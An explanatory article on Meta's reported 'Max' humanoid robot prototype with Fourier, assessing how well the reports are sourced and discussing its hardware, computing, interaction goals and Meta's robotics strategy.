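# Meta's "Max" humanoid robot prototype, built with the Chinese company Fourier

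## What was reported about Max, and how well is it established?

Max is a prototype humanoid robot that Meta reportedly built with the Shanghai robotics company Fourier over about three months in 2026. The two companies are reportedly working on a second version, Max 2. The Information, a subscription technology news site, first reported the project on October 31, 2026, in *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, citing unnamed "people familiar with the initiative". Meta told the site that the work with Fourier was for internal research and experimentation, and that it had no plan to sell the prototypes. Fourier has neither confirmed nor denied the story.

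Fourier makes humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso, two arms and two legs in roughly human proportions. The company began in 2015 with robots for medical rehabilitation, according to *Meta’s reported humanoid robot tie-up with Fourier spotlights China-US robotics complementarity* (Liu and Tao, 2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Meta comes to robotics from software. It is interested in embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Its most relevant software is Muse, a name Meta uses for both its current AI models and a consumer AI agent that runs on them. One of the models, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 after what Fortune (2026) described as a nine-month rebuild of the company's AI technology. An AI agent is software that can carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf, as well as answer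 questions.

### The reported timeline

Only subscribers can read The Information's full article. Other readers have to rely on summaries, at least seven of which appeared by November 3, in English, Chinese, Japanese, German and Hungarian. Where several summaries agree, they are good evidence of what The Information published, but their agreement doesn't confirm its claims because all of them are based on the same article.

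One of the fullest reports is 凤凰网's *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人* (2026), a November 3 summary in Chinese on the news portal ifeng. BigGo ファイナンス's *メタ、中国のフーリエと3カ月で「Max」ヒューマノイドロボットを開発* (2026), from a Japanese financial news site, agrees with it on nearly every point that both cover. Both describe Max as about 1.5 meters tall and 48 kilograms, and both report that Li-Chen Miller, the Meta vice president responsible for robotics products, worked from Fourier's Shanghai factory for nearly two months. They also report that Meta showed the robot to a group of employees at an internal robotics summit in late August and that work on Max 2 began in September.

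| When (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late May or early June | Work on Max begins | Inference from the reported duration and the August showing |
| Late August | Meta shows Max to some employees at an internal robotics summit | Unnamed sources, through The Information |
| September | Meta and Fourier begin Max 2 | Unnamed sources, through The Information |
| October 31 | The Information publishes its report, and Reuters relays it | Public record |
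| November 2 | Fourier and its chief executive answer Chinese journalists without confirming anything | The journalists' own reports |

For the first row, BigGo ファイナンス puts the start about three months before the August showing but gives no calendar date. Counting back from late August gives late May or early June, assuming Max was finished only shortly before employees saw it. If the robot was ready by July, the work began in the spring. It is also unclear whether the three months began with the first design meeting or only when engineers started assembling parts. If Miller's stay in Shanghai fell wholly within the period, the Meta vice president was on site for about two thirds of it. 凤凰网 describes Miller as taking a direct part in the development.

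According to 凤凰网, the engineers built on the hardware and experience of Fourier's three earlier generations of humanoids, changing such things as the body's proportions and the structure of the head. The "three months" therefore refers to adapting an existing line of robots, which is much more plausible than developing a new humanoid from scratch in that time.

Some Chinese outlets date the report to November 1, probably because Saturday afternoon in the United States is already Sunday in Shanghai.

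### Who stands behind which claim

Most of what the public knows about Max comes only from The Information's unnamed sources, including the robot's name, its measurements, the three months, Miller's stay, the August summit and everything about Max 2. The word "people" implies at least two sources, but "familiar with the initiative" could describe an engineer who worked on the robot or an employee who sat in the audience in August. The details are specific, and Meta could easily have contradicted several of them, such as a named executive's whereabouts. Meta does not appear to have disputed any of them when it answered the site's questions. That counts a little in their favor, but it doesn't confirm them, because companies often decline to go through a story line by line.

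Meta's on-the-record comments are the firmest evidence available, because Meta has direct knowledge of the project. According to 凤凰网's summary, a spokesperson said the cooperation with Fourier was mainly for internal research and experimentation, with no current plan to sell "these prototypes". The spokesperson also said that Meta, like the rest of the industry, has to deal with parts that are hard to buy in the United States. These comments establish that Meta works with Fourier, that prototypes exist, and what Meta says they are for, but not how long they took to build, what they can do or what comes next.

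Meta's remark about sales also covers only the prototype, so it neither confirms nor rules out a plan to sell a later machine. The Information's sources apparently described such a plan. *傅里叶帮Meta研发机器人原型，打造“Muse物理化身”*, a short item on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), cites people familiar with the project as saying that the ultimate goal is a finished consumer product, with no launch date yet. TechNode's *Meta reportedly builds humanoid robot prototype with China’s Fourier* (2026) likewise presents the current units as a step toward a future consumer robot.

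The summaries disagree over who said that no launch date has been set. 钛媒体 attributes this to the unnamed sources, whereas BigGo ファイナンス reports that Meta itself told The Information that the timing of a launch is undecided. If Meta had said this on the record, it would have come close to admitting that it means to launch something. The other summaries of Meta's reply mention only that the robot is for research and that Meta has no plan to sell it, so the safer reading is that the comment on timing came from the sources.

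Outlets disagree on whether Meta confirmed the partnership. PCWPlus' *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026), a Hungarian summary of November 1, says that the company confirmed the collaboration. The next morning, 凤凰网's *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026), a shorter item on the same Chinese portal, said that Meta had not yet publicly confirmed it. Both can be right in a sense, because Meta seems to have made no announcement and only answered questions from one news site, whose report most readers could see only at second hand. But a spokesperson explained the purpose of the cooperation, as the portal's longer summary of November 3 reported, and so acknowledged that it exists. "Not confirmed by either company" is therefore too strong for the partnership itself, though it remains accurate for most of the details.

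Fourier has disclosed much less. On Monday, November 2, the company told the Global Times that it would share any further updates through official channels, and Liu and Tao noted that it had not formally confirmed the collaboration. The expert they quoted, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, began one comment with "If the reported partnership is accurate". On the same day, Fourier's founder and chief executive, Gu Jie, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that it was not convenient to reply for the time being. His answer was widely repeated, for example in 每经网's *Meta与中国企业合作开发人形机器人？* (2026). These stock replies are weak evidence and do not amount to tacit confirmation, although a supplier with a confidentiality agreement would probably answer this way, and a company with no partnership to hide could easily have issued a denial.

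Reuters relayed the story within hours. Its *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026) is two sentences long, and in the second Reuters says it could not immediately verify the report. News agencies routinely add such a line when they pass on another outlet's exclusive. It means that Reuters had not found its own confirmation that Saturday, and it does not signal that its reporters doubted the story. The caveat stayed in as the item spread, for example in AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026), published in Singapore the next day. The many republished copies brought the story to more readers but added no independent confirmation.

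### A rival account from Chinese industry sources

The one article that draws on its own sources, 凤凰网's *傅利叶融资困局* (2026), describes the partnership differently. For the November 2 article, about Fourier's trouble raising money, the reporter Zhang Yuqi spoke to several people in the industry. They described Fourier as an original design manufacturer, which designs and builds products for other companies to use or sell under their own names. They said Fourier supplied only a few sample machines to Meta, and did the same for Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They denied that there was any large order or long-term joint development, and said Fourier had covered costs itself to win famous customers.

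These people are anonymous, like The Information's sources, and the article doesn't show how close they were to the project. But they disagree with The Information mainly about what to call the relationship, and they take it for granted that Fourier built machines for Meta. If they have their own knowledge and weren't just commenting on a story they had read, they give that claim some independent support.

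Their description is harder to reconcile with the reports that a Meta vice president spent nearly two months in the factory and that a second robot followed immediately. But customers do send staff to contract manufacturers, so both accounts may be true. Nearly everything either set of sources has claimed would be consistent with a few sample machines built on Fourier's existing designs, with a good deal of attention from Meta. In that case, "built with Fourier" is a fair description, but "joint development program" would go beyond the evidence.

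Job advertisements are another way to check the reports, because anyone could read them. Liu and Tao found that Meta had advertised for a robotics supplier development engineer in Shanghai in September, and for a product design engineer for its Robotics Studio in Shenzhen in October. As far as the coverage shows, the advertisements don't mention Max, and Meta could want such staff for other robots. But they do show that Meta was building up robot hardware work in China in the same weeks that Max 2 reportedly began.

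The job advertisements also don't fit well with Meta's references to internal research, though the mismatch is a little one. 凤凰网 describes the Shanghai post as meant to help move robots from prototypes to production at scale. An advertisement indicates what a new employee might do in the coming years and does not prove that Meta has approved a product. But it is public evidence, independent of any leak, that Meta's interest extends beyond a laboratory machine.

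### A remark that changed speakers

Outlets differ on who at Meta linked humanoid robots to its Muse agent, and how firmly. According to 钛媒体, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has presented humanoids inside the company as the "physical embodiment" of Muse, a way for it to carry out real tasks in a home. Hintze's *Meta bringt seine KI auf zwei Beine*, a German summary for Notebookcheck, also names Bosworth but describes humanoids as a *possible* embodiment of Muse. BigGo ファイナンス attributes the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

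The Japanese version changes both the speaker and what he was talking about. Bosworth was reportedly discussing humanoid robots in general and Muse the agent, but the Japanese version has Zuckerberg discussing this particular robot and Muse the AI model. Later, without naming a speaker, the same article makes the more modest claim that people inside Meta see humanoids as a possible physical extension of the Muse agent.

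The remark was very probably Bosworth's. Two summaries in different languages attribute it to him, and the subject tags on The Information's web page include his name and "ai agent muse" but not Zuckerberg's name. The attribution also fits the division of work at Meta, where Bosworth oversees an applied AI engineering group that, Fortune reported, the company set up in March 2026. The error matters because a chief executive calling one machine the body of the company's flagship AI would come close to announcing a product, while a technology chief telling colleagues what humanoids might become would be describing a direction for research. Even the better-supported version is a remark made inside Meta that reached the public through unnamed people, and Bosworth's exact words are not available.

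### The record since early November

The story has changed little since its first few days. Coverage continued at least until November 11, when Sandle (2026), in *Meta's Max brings the 'Rosie the Robot' dream closer*, took the prototype's existence as given and discussed how well a robot would have to understand a home to work in it. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a fuller confirmation from Meta, a formal statement from Fourier, or a correction by The Information. Both companies have had a month to deny the story, and the absence of a denial makes an outright invention unlikely. The individual details are about as well established as they were on October 31.

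## What is Max made of, and what is it meant to do?

Max is a small humanoid robot that weighs 48 kilograms and stands 1.5 meters tall, about the height of a twelve-year-old. It has a screen for a face, speakers in its chest, two five-fingered hands and an NVIDIA computer that runs its AI. Meta wants robots that can do household tasks, and most of these parts suit that purpose. The published details describe only Max's equipment and Meta's intentions, with no test results to show how well the parts work.

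### The body and its weight

An American kitchen counter is usually about 0.9 meters high, and wall cupboards start at about 1.4 meters. A robot 1.5 meters tall could work at the counter and probably reach the lowest cupboard shelf, though not the top one. Legs would in principle let it step over a toy or climb stairs, which is difficult for a robot on wheels.

A robot standing on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If the battery runs out, a motor fails or someone presses an emergency stop, the robot may fall on whatever is next to it, which in a home could be a small child.

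A short calculation gives an idea of the danger. The energy that a toppling object releases is its mass times the strength of gravity times the distance its center of mass drops:

48 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.75 m ≈ 350 joules

Only the mass in this calculation comes from the reports. The 0.75 meters assumes that Max's center of mass is at half its height, although a heavy battery in the chest would raise it and heavy legs would lower it. The calculation also assumes that the robot starts upright and motionless, that its motors add no energy, and that its center of mass drops all the way to the floor. Because the body has thickness, the center of mass would stop perhaps ten centimeters higher, which reduces the total to a little over 300 joules. A fall from standing should therefore release about 350 joules at most.

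A ten-kilogram weight dropped from 3.6 meters releases the same amount of energy. If Max fell like a stiff, uniform rod hinged at the feet, its head would hit the floor at about 6.6 meters per second (24 kilometers per hour). How badly a fall would hurt someone depends on which part of the robot hits them and how hard its surface is. A robot could also soften a fall by bending its knees if its motors still had power.

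Making the robot smaller sharply reduces the energy of a fall, because that energy depends on both mass and height. By the same method, a 70-kilogram humanoid 1.75 meters tall would release about 600 joules. A light robot is also easier to pick up after a fall, although 48 kilograms is still too much for many people to lift alone.

### Hands, face and voice

According to TechNode, Max's hands can pick up small objects, which tidying a room often requires. BigGo ファイナンス says only that the hands are designed to grip such objects, and Liu and Tao also mention only their purpose. None of these accounts describes a test, so it is safer to say that the hands are designed for this.

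A simple two-fingered gripper can lift many household objects. Five fingers are more useful for objects shaped for the human hand, such as scissors or a spray bottle, which needs one finger to squeeze the trigger while the others hold the bottle. But a five-fingered hand has more small parts that can break.

Engineers judge a hand's dexterity by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent movements its joints allow, rather than by its number of fingers. An elbow that only bends has one degree of freedom. An arm needs at least six, three for position and three for orientation, to put its hand at any point within reach and at any angle. With a seventh, the elbow can move clear of a cupboard door while the hand stays still. Some five-fingered robot hands have only about six motors, so each finger curls as a single unit. Others can move nearly every joint separately, which makes it much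 easier to turn a key or shift a pen within the grip. Max's hands could be either kind.

Hintze also reported that Max's face is a display that can imitate human expressions. Unlike a mechanical face, a screen has no moving parts, and designers can change its expressions in software. A face can help people near a household robot tell what it is about to do. The speakers in Max's chest let it answer aloud.

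### The computer

Max's computer is a Jetson Thor, a roughly coaster-sized module that the American chip company NVIDIA makes for robots. This detail clearly comes from the original story, since The Information tagged it "nvidia jetson thor".

The name covers several versions. NVIDIA's January 2026 datasheet describes two, the T5000 and the T4000. The prices below are for orders of at least 1,000 modules and come from Notebookcheck's July 2026 article *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*.

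| | T5000 | T4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak AI computing power | 2,070 teraflops | 1,200 teraflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 64 GB |
| Power draw | 40–130 watts | 40–70 watts |
| Price before July 2026 | $2,999 | $1,999 |
| Price from July 2026 | $4,999 | $2,999 |

The coverage doesn't identify which version of the NVIDIA module Max uses. NVIDIA has announced two smaller versions, the T3000 and the T2000, but they won't go on sale until the first quarter of 2027. That date comes from Callaghan (2026), the chief product officer of Connect Tech, which builds systems around the modules. Max therefore almost certainly has a T5000 or a T4000, unless NVIDIA gave Meta an early sample.

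One teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. The peak figures apply only if the AI model stores its numbers coarsely, in four bits each, and contains many zeros that the chip can skip. Without the zeros, the T5000's figure falls by half to 1,035 teraflops, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025), a technical article for NVIDIA.

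Maheshwari also gives speeds for particular models, which are more informative. In tests that allowed up to eight requests at once, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, produced about 151 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A model with 70 billion parameters produced about 13. The module can therefore run a small model fast enough for conversation, but a large one is slow. A model with a trillion parameters would not fit in the T5000's memory, because it would need 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, about four times what the module has.

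Although a data center has far more computing power, NVIDIA argues for running the AI models on the robot because it has to process several streams of sensor data at once, respond with little delay, and depend less on a distant server. NVIDIA sells the hardware, but its argument is clearly right for keeping the robot balanced. A uniform rod of Max's height, tipping about its base from a lean of one degree, reaches ten degrees in a little under a second. The controller has to correct the lean many times in that second, so if it ran on a remote server, a half-second Wi-Fi dropout could be enough to make the robot fall.

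The case for onboard computing is weaker for decisions that don't need a quick response. In NVIDIA (2025), the press release for Jetson Thor's launch, Brett Adcock, the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, said that capable humanoids depend on running powerful AI models directly on the robot. But taking two extra seconds to work out where the clean towels go would only slow a robot down, so it could send that question to a data center and keep the balancing on board.

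Maheshwari describes a similar division. At the lowest level in a humanoid, software connects to the sensors and motors. The next layer controls movement in real time, with as little delay as possible. Recognizing objects and planning a grasp or a route can take slightly longer, and conversation or planning a whole task can take longer still. Jetson Thor can split its graphics processor into isolated parts, so that generating a long answer doesn't take computing power from more urgent work.

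Max seems to follow this pattern. According to 钛媒体, it has a separate software platform for motion control alongside the Jetson Thor. This platform presumably handles balance and joint movements, while the AI models interpret what the robot sees and hears. 钛媒体 doesn't say whether Meta or Fourier wrote the software, or whether it runs on the Jetson module or another processor. It is also unclear whether any version of Muse ran on Max.

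NVIDIA named Meta as an early adopter of Jetson Thor in August 2025, before Meta began work on Max. Meta could therefore plausibly have chosen the computer, though it is also a common choice among robot makers.

Engineers often start with the developer kit, which adds a circuit board with connectors, a fan and a power supply. The kit cost $3,499 at launch, and NVIDIA's online store page, *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, listed it at $5,499 in August 2026. NVIDIA gave no reason for the July increase, but Notebookcheck reported that industry observers suspect the rising cost of memory chips. The price hardly matters for a handful of prototypes, but a computer that costs several thousand dollars would be a serious obstacle for a consumer robot.

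The T3000, which isn't out yet, could help with this. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of the T5000's. Callaghan, whose company stands to gain from such sales, expects it to run many AI models at a similar speed with about half the size and power. A smaller and cheaper computer would suit a home robot better than the one in the prototype.

### How Max is supposed to interact with people

Meta reportedly also set targets for how Max should behave around people. It should hear a voice from five meters away, read gestures from three meters, keep eye contact, and show whether it is listening, thinking or confused. The available coverage gives no evidence that Max has met any of these targets.

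Some outlets report the goals for Max as existing features. *Meta створила гуманоїда для ШІ Muse* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists cameras and sensors that recognize gestures up to three meters away and voices up to five meters away as part of Max's design. InternetUA got its information from another Ukrainian outlet, which got it from The Information, so the article is poor evidence that the robot can do these things.

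Five meters is roughly the length of a large living room, so a robot that met the voice target could respond to someone calling from the sofa. Understanding speech at that distance is difficult. In the open, a voice is about 14 decibels quieter at five meters than at one. Indoors, echoes from the walls keep the voice from fading as much, but they also blur the words. The robot's motors and cooling fan are also much closer to its microphones than the person speaking. A phone avoids most of these problems because its owner holds it close.

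The shorter distance for gestures makes sense because a hand appears smaller in a camera's picture the farther away it is. Gestures would be useful in a home because people often point instead of describing. A robot can't follow "Put that over there" unless it can see where the person is pointing.

To make eye contact, the robot has to find a person's face and direct its gaze there. A flat screen makes the second step awkward because a face looking straight out of a flat image seems to look at everyone in the room, so two people couldn't be sure which of them the robot was addressing. Turning the whole head or using a curved display would solve this. The summaries don't include the shape of Max's screen or how far its head can turn.

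The signals for listening, thinking and confusion address a more practical problem. If the robot stands still for three seconds after a request, the person can't tell whether it heard and will probably repeat the request. Small models on a Jetson Thor can avoid much of the wait. In NVIDIA's tests, two models with about 3 billion parameters each began to answer in less than 0.2 seconds, even with 16 requests at once. A larger model, or one in a data center, may take longer, and a "thinking" face would show that the robot is working on the request. Confusion could be the most valuable signal, because it invites the person to rephrase the request before the robot makes a mistake. But the software first has to detect its own uncertainty, which is much harder than displaying it.

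### What changes in Max 2

The reported changes for Max 2 are a redesigned torso, better hands, a projector and extra sensors for stairs. Work on it began within weeks of the August showing, so the changes may well address shortcomings the engineers found in Max, though some could have been planned from the start.

According to 钛媒体, Max 2 will have an improved hand mechanism for handling objects more precisely. This suggests that the first Max's hands weren't precise enough. Because the change is mechanical, the engineers apparently didn't expect better software alone to fix the problem.

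The new sensors are supposed to help the robot go up and down stairs. Cameras in a humanoid's head may have a poor view of its feet, especially when it carries a laundry basket, and on the way down it has to find an edge that is partly out of sight. Max may therefore be unable to use stairs reliably, or at all. Falls are also much worse on stairs. Falling down a flight 2.5 meters high would release about 1,200 joules on top of the 350 from toppling over. A company could reasonably keep a prototype on one floor until it had solved these problems.

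A projector would let the robot show pictures or text without removing the face from its screen. For example, it could project a recipe, which is tedious to listen to, onto a wall or kitchen counter. The surface would need to be pale and the room not too bright.

The reason for the new torso has not been made public. It could make room for the projector or a larger battery, improve the cooling, move the center of mass, or let the robot bend farther to reach the floor. BigGo ファイナンス reports that the second prototype will have other routine improvements and lists its height, weight and computer as undisclosed.

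### What the reports leave out

Several figures that a buyer or a robotics engineer would ask for first are missing from the published accounts of Max:

- Battery life. At its limit of 130 watts, a T5000 would use 260 watt-hours in two hours, about as much as four typical laptop batteries hold, and the motors need power as well.
- Walking speed, and whether Max can walk without a support frame or a person beside it.
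- Payload, meaning how much it can lift and carry. A pot with four liters of water weighs more than four kilograms, and the robot has to hold it away from its body.
- Degrees of freedom, in the hands or in the body as a whole.
- Cost. The computer's list price is public, but the prices of the motors, hands and battery are not.
- Success rates on chores. BigGo ファイナンス mentions the August showing to employees but no task that Max performed there. Even a successful demonstration would leave open how often the robot fails, and whether it acted on its own or by teleoperation, with a person controlling it from a distance.

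## Why does Meta want a household robot?

Meta's executives have given two reasons for building humanoid robots. The older one, from early 2025, is to supply AI, sensors and software to other robot makers. The newer one, which technology chief Andrew Bosworth reportedly told colleagues, is that a humanoid could be a body for Muse, Meta's AI agent. Meta could license software without selling a robot, whereas giving Muse a body suggests more strongly that Meta would sell its own, though Muse could also run on other companies' machines.

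### From research to a robotics group

Meta studied parts of the problem long before it planned a robot. In 2019, its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory released Habitat, a simulator in which software agents practice moving through three-dimensional scans of real homes. In 2020, it published the design of DIGIT, a fingertip sensor with a tiny camera that films a soft gel from the inside as the gel presses against an object. A year later, FAIR and a group of universities announced Ego4D, more than 3,000 hours of video recorded by people wearing cameras during everyday activities. In *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots*, Paul and Varghese (2025) describe the aim of Meta's research in this field as developing AI assistants that can look, listen and find their way around a physical space.

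Meta made robots a product plan on February 14, 2025, when Bosworth announced a robotics group in an internal memo. Reuters and Bloomberg saw the memo, so its contents are much better established than most of the details about Max. The group would work on "consumer humanoid robots with a goal of maximising Llama's platform capabilities". Llama was Meta's main family of AI models at the time. The group belonged to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, which had lost about $5 billion in the previous quarter.

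Bosworth argued in the memo that Reality Labs already had much of the technology it needed, such as hand tracking and sensors that stay on all day. Executives also hoped to use data from Meta's headsets and glasses, according to *Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by The Edge Malaysia. For example, a recording from camera glasses worn while loading a dishwasher shows where the hands go and in what order, from roughly the viewpoint a humanoid would have.

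Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the group would start with household chores and could hire about 100 engineers in 2025. Several other robot makers were concentrating on warehouses and factories, but Meta's customers are mostly individuals. Homes are also harder for robots to work in. Meta's executives reportedly considered humanoids harder to develop than self-driving cars, because city streets are fairly standard and every home has a different layout. A household robot moves much more slowly than a car at 50 miles per hour, which reduces the danger, but people stand much closer to it. The group therefore planned safety tools for cases such as a hand caught in a joint or a robot that loses power partway through a task.

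### Who runs the work now

Two divisions share the work. Meta Robotics Studio, which seems to be the later name of the group in Reality Labs, develops the underlying technology for humanoids, including hardware. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, works on the models.

Bosworth chose Marc Whitten to lead the robotics group. Whitten, who confirmed the new job to GeekWire, had just resigned as chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. He had experience with products that other companies build on, having been a founding engineer of Microsoft's Xbox and a senior executive at Unity, whose software many game studios use. Li-Chen Miller, the vice president who reportedly spent nearly two months at Fourier's factory, previously worked on smart glasses. According to Chang and Hsiao's *Meta Platforms accelerates robotics efforts with leadership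 changes and expanded hiring*, Miller became the robotics team's first product manager in October 2025.

Most of the other names come from Bosworth's September 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Heath, whose newsletter The Verge syndicates. The interview is Heath (2025), *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'*.

| Person | Role | Most recent account |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer; set up the robotics effort at Mark Zuckerberg's direction | November 2026 |
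| Marc Whitten | Head of the robotics team | September 2025 |
| Li-Chen Miller | Vice president responsible for robotics products | November 2026 |
| Ning Li | Head of robotics engineering | September 2025 |
| Sangbae Kim | Roboticist, hired from MIT | September 2025 |
| Jinsong Yu | Senior engineer, previously software architect of Meta's Orion glasses prototype | September 2025 |
| Alexandr Wang | Head of Meta's AI division | September 2026 |
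| Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang | Robot AI researchers in Superintelligence Labs | May 2026 |

There is no public sign that any of these people has left. But that is weak evidence that the four whose roles were last in the news more than a year ago are still there, especially since Meta began cutting about a tenth of its staff in May 2026. Elsewhere at Meta, Yann LeCun, the AI scientist who had long pressed for models that understand physical space, left around the end of 2025 to start a company. Andrew Tulloch, a researcher in Alexandr Wang's division, is also leaving, according to Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026).

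### An Android for robots

Bosworth told Heath that humanoids were Meta's next "AR size bet", a reference to the billions it has spent on augmented reality. Meta was already building its own humanoid, which employees called "Metabot". It isn't clear whether Max developed from Metabot or replaced it. But Bosworth wanted Meta to develop the software and license it to any company, "as long as your robot meets these specs", rather than become a robot manufacturer.

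The model for this is Android, the operating system that Google supplies to phone makers. Bloomberg's sources had made the same comparison in February, and also compared the plan to Qualcomm, whose chips are in many of those phones. By then Meta had begun discussing the idea with robot makers, including Unitree and Figure AI. Part of the appeal is probably independence from Apple and Google. People mostly use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on phones, where those two companies control the operating system and can change the rules. If household robots become common, Meta would rather own their operating system itself.

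The comparison is imperfect because phones were much more alike in 2008 than humanoid robots are now. Nearly every smartphone has a touchscreen, a camera and a radio, and an app that responds to a tap on one phone will respond to a tap on another. Robot makers haven't settled on a standard hand, set of sensors or number of joints.

This matters a great deal for the kind of AI that moves a robot. Many developers use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs movements, often as a target angle for each joint. A model that learned on a hand with six motors outputs six numbers for that hand, and a hand with twenty motors needs twenty. Robots with identical joints can still differ in the length of their arms or the position of their cameras. With an arm 60 centimeters long, an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the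 fingertips by

0.6 m × tan(1°) ≈ 0.01 m

or about a centimeter, which can be the difference between grasping a glass and knocking it over. Training one model on recordings from many robots reduces the problem, but a new body usually still needs some training data of its own.

Bosworth's condition about specifications is a reasonable answer. Google requires phone makers to pass compatibility tests before they can ship its apps, and Meta could likewise require a certain type of hand, certain cameras and a minimum amount of computing power. But someone first has to find out which hand and cameras are good enough, which is hard to do without a robot. Bloomberg's sources gave this as a reason for building prototypes even if Meta never released one. Google did much the same when it worked with the Taiwanese manufacturer HTC on the first Android phone.

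Finding customers for Meta's AI may be harder. Tesla and Figure develop their own AI, and *Meta buys a humanoid brain* (Mossalgue, 2026) reported that Figure trains its model, Helix, on data from every robot it ships. A company that regards its AI as its main advantage has little reason to replace it with Meta's. Manufacturers with good hardware and no large AI lab are more likely to license Meta's AI, but they can also turn to NVIDIA or Google, which both offer models for other companies' robots.

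The terms have also become less clear since the memo. Developers could download Llama and run it themselves, which made it well suited for outsiders to build on. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) reports that Muse Spark, the first language model from Superintelligence Labs, is proprietary. Meta is still working on open models, so robot makers might get either kind.

### Is dexterity a software problem?

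Bosworth bases his case for the platform plan on his view that hardware is hard but "the bottleneck is the software," as he told Heath. Using Heath's glass of water as an example, he said that robots can already run and do flips because the ground under them is stable and predictable, but a robot reaching for the glass would probably crush it or spill the water.

A little mechanics shows why. When two fingers pinch a glass from opposite sides, friction has to support its weight. If each finger presses with force *N*, the glass has mass *m*, gravity is *g* and the coefficient of friction is *μ*, the glass stays up only if

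2*μN* ≥ *mg*, so *N* ≥ *mg* / 2*μ*

A half-full glass might weigh 0.5 kilograms. If the glass is dry and the friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons, roughly the weight of half a liter of water. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the minimum rises to about 12 newtons, which could crumple a thin plastic cup. A camera can't measure friction directly. People feel the object begin to slip and tighten their grip within a fraction of a second, usually without noticing.

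Bosworth said that this "sensor loop" doesn't exist yet for a humanoid. His example was taking keys out of a jeans pocket, where a camera sees only cloth. Meta would have to collect the data itself, and Superintelligence Labs was helping to build a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. This lets a robot compare several possible movements before making one. FAIR had released an early example, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan simple grasping and placing for a robot arm.

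Bosworth also doubted Tesla's approach. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, and he couldn't see where the equivalent data for robots would come from. The objection is a good one, since people won't buy a robot that can't yet do anything useful, but it also applies to Meta, which has far more recordings of human hands than of robot hands. Figure has at least started to gather robot data by putting its own robots to work.

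The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much more pessimistic. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that spending billions of dollars on training will not make the current machines dexterous. Much of the problem, he says, is touch. Human hands have thousands of touch receptors, and a video of somebody folding a shirt records none of what they feel. If he is right, more video would be of limited help, however good the model.

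If Brooks is right, dexterity is not only a software problem. Bosworth's own example of the keys is partly about fingertip sensors, which are hardware. Meta knows this, since FAIR spent years working on such sensors. The mechanical change planned for Max 2's hands also suggests that hardware matters. But a robot with better hands still has to learn how hard to squeeze a plastic cup, so the hardware and the training data have to improve together. This is a good reason for a company that mainly wants to sell software to have its own robot.

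Bosworth also told Heath that a hand doesn't need 23 degrees of freedom and that he would be content with "two thumbs", apparently meaning something closer to a gripper. Max, however, has five fingers on each hand. Meta may have changed its mind, or it may have used a hand that Fourier could supply quickly.

### Assured Robot Intelligence

Meta bought expertise in this area on May 1, 2026, when it closed its purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI), a startup about a year old with some 20 employees in San Diego and New York. It didn't disclose the price. Mossalgue described ARI's work as foundation models for humanoids doing household tasks. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Few details of ARI's models are public. Its website had a single page with no information about its software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup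 Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that ARI's technology should let robots "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors". A representative was more specific in ICTbusiness' *Meta Acquires Startup Assured Robot Intelligence*, mentioning robot control, self-learning and whole-body humanoid control. Whole-body control matters for chores because a humanoid taking a pan from a low cupboard has to bend its knees, shift its hips and keep its balance while its hand closes on the pan. Separate programs for the legs and arms can work against each other.

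The founders' earlier academic work gives a better idea of what Meta was buying. Lerrel Pinto, a professor at New York University, had also co-founded Fauna Robotics, a humanoid company that he left in 2025 and that Amazon bought in March 2026. In *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Pinto and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, tested a system called Dobb-E in ten New York homes. A person spent about five minutes demonstrating a task, such as opening a drawer, with a cheap grabbing stick that had an iPhone attached. A wheeled robot with a simple gripper then tried the task, and it succeeded 81 percent of the time across 109 tasks. That was impressive for so little instruction, but the tasks were short, and a robot that fails about one time in five would need a lot of supervision.

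Xiaolong Wang, formerly a researcher at NVIDIA, had studied how humanoids can learn directly from people. *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* (2025), from Wang's group at the University of California San Diego, treats a person as another kind of humanoid. The researchers recorded people's head and hand movements from a first-person viewpoint, then trained one model on those recordings and a smaller set from robots. Adding the human data, which was much quicker to collect than robot data, helped the robot handle situations outside its robot training data.

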